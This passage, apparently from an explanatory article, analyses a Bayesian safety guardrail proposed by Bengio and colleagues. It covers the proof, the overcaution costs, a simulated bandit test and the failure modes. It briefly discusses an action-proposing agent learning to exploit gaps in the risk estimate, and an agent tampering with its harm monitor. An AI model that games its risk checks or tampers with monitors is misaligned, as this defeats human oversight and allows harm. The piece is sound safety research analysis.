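3. Use the highest harm probability that any of these theories gives.

The proof shows that the correct theory is unlikely to lose most of its weight. Suppose the correct theory starts with prior weight w and generates the data. Then one divided by its posterior weight never rises on average from one observation to the next. Bengio and colleagues compare this quantity to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. The chance that such a price ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ, because otherwise investors could expect to profit by buying the stock and selling it if it reached that price. So, with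 probability at least 1 − δ, the correct theory's weight never falls below δw.

If α is less than δw, the guardrail keeps the correct theory, and its bound is at least the correct harm probability for every action it considers. The result doesn't require independent data, and δ limits the chance of failure over the whole sequence of actions rather than for each action separately.

In the patch example, the leading theory predicts that the patch is harmless, and the network gives the theory that predicts harm 1/1,000 of its correct weight. The table shows what each guardrail does with a threshold of 10⁻⁶.

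| Guardrail | Correct weight (10⁻³) | Network's weight (10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|
| Average over theories | blocks | releases |
| Most alarming theory, α = 10⁻² | releases | releases |
| Most alarming theory, α = 10⁻⁴ | blocks | releases |
| Most alarming theory, α = 10⁻⁷ | blocks | blocks |

With α = 10⁻⁷, the thousandfold error in the weight makes no difference, because the guardrail keeps the harmful theory either way and uses its one-in-ten chance of catastrophe as the bound. A designer who knows that the network never underestimates a weight by more than a factor of 1,000 can divide α by 1,000 to compensate. But the rule doesn't correct errors in the harm probability that a theory gives. If the network estimates that the harmful theory implies a risk of 10⁻⁷ instead of one in ten, the guardrail releases the patch whatever the value of α.

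Bengio and colleagues also prove a looser bound, which multiplies each theory's posterior weight by its harm probability, takes the highest product and divides it by δw. Suppose the harmful theory is correct, its prior weight w is 0.001, and δ is 0.01. With the correct posterior weights, the bound on its harm probability is 0.001 × 0.1/10⁻⁵, or 10, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

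### What the caution costs

The cautious rule can block an action because of a theory that adds almost nothing to the expected risk. Suppose α is 10⁻⁷ and a theory with a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁷ gives an action a harm probability of 10⁻⁵. The theory adds 2 × 10⁻¹² to the average, but the guardrail has to block the action. With a broad enough set of theories, some theory of that weight may give almost any action a harm probability high enough to block it.

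A strict guarantee requires an even smaller α. If the bound fails, the guardrail might allow a disastrous action, so a designer who wants a total risk near one in a million needs a δ of about 10⁻⁶. With a prior weight of 0.001 on the correct theory, α must then be below 10⁻⁹. If the prior halves a theory's weight for every bit needed to describe it, and the correct theory takes 100 bits, its prior weight is about 8 × 10⁻³¹ and α must be below 8 × 10⁻³⁷.

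Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. A hidden string of ten zeros and ones, one of 1,024 possible strings, determined each arm's average reward. The machine exploded if a reward was too high, and each game lasted at most 25 turns. They compared several guardrails over 10,000 games, including one that averaged over the theories and one that was given the correct theory.

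The cautious guardrail rejected nearly every action when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. As α approached 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like the guardrail that averaged over theories, and sometimes had both more explosions and less reward. The experiment doesn't show that the cautious rule balances safety and reward better than averaging when the posterior is exact. Any advantage would have to come from protecting against errors in the weights, which this experiment didn't test.

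The guarantee also covered only very small values of α. Each string had a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a 95 per cent guarantee required α below about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The frequent underestimates for dangerous actions occurred at much larger values of α. The blocking thresholds went up to 0.1, and an agent taking 25 actions, each with a risk of 0.1, would have a 93 per cent chance of causing an explosion. The experiment provides little evidence about risks near one in a million.

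Bengio and colleagues describe limiting this overcaution as an open problem. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, which might help the system rule out theories that treat safe actions as dangerous.

### When the correct theory is missing

The proof assumes that the correct theory has a positive prior weight and that the guardrail can calculate the posterior exactly. A real system may leave out the correct theory, or its neural network may give that theory a weight of zero. Lowering α can't correct either error, and it can't help if the guardrail searches only a sample of explanations and misses the harmful one.

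More data may not reveal that the correct theory is missing. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a prior that allows only two theories, one in which the coin is biased towards heads and one in which it is equally biased towards tails. The posterior never settles, however long the experiment continues. A run of heads can move nearly all the probability to the first theory, and enough tails can then move it to the second.

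Even when the posterior contains the correct theory, finding the most alarming plausible theory requires a separate search for each action. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior itself. A search that stops too soon can only lower the bound. They also ask how to stop the agent that proposes actions from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate. Such an agent would tend to choose actions whose danger the search misses, so the failure rate on ordinary test questions could be far lower than the rate on the actions it proposes. In a note introducing Bengio's post about the paper, one of the paper's co-authors agrees that the hard part is obtaining a Bayesian oracle.

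The rule protects against one kind of theory that data alone can't rule out. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the monitoring system records harm. While the monitor works, the two make the same predictions, so the evidence doesn't change their relative weights. The rule keeps both theories if α is small enough. If tampering with the monitor counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper, before any data distinguish the two theories.

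To measure how often the system loses a theory that matters, a developer could build test problems with known harmful explanations and check whether the guardrail keeps them. If it kept all of them in 3,000 independent problems, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate would be one in 1,000. If a lost theory would have given a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, that failure rate would still allow a risk of one in 10,000 per dangerous action, which is a hundred times the threshold. The test problems would also contain only explanations that somebody had already thought of.
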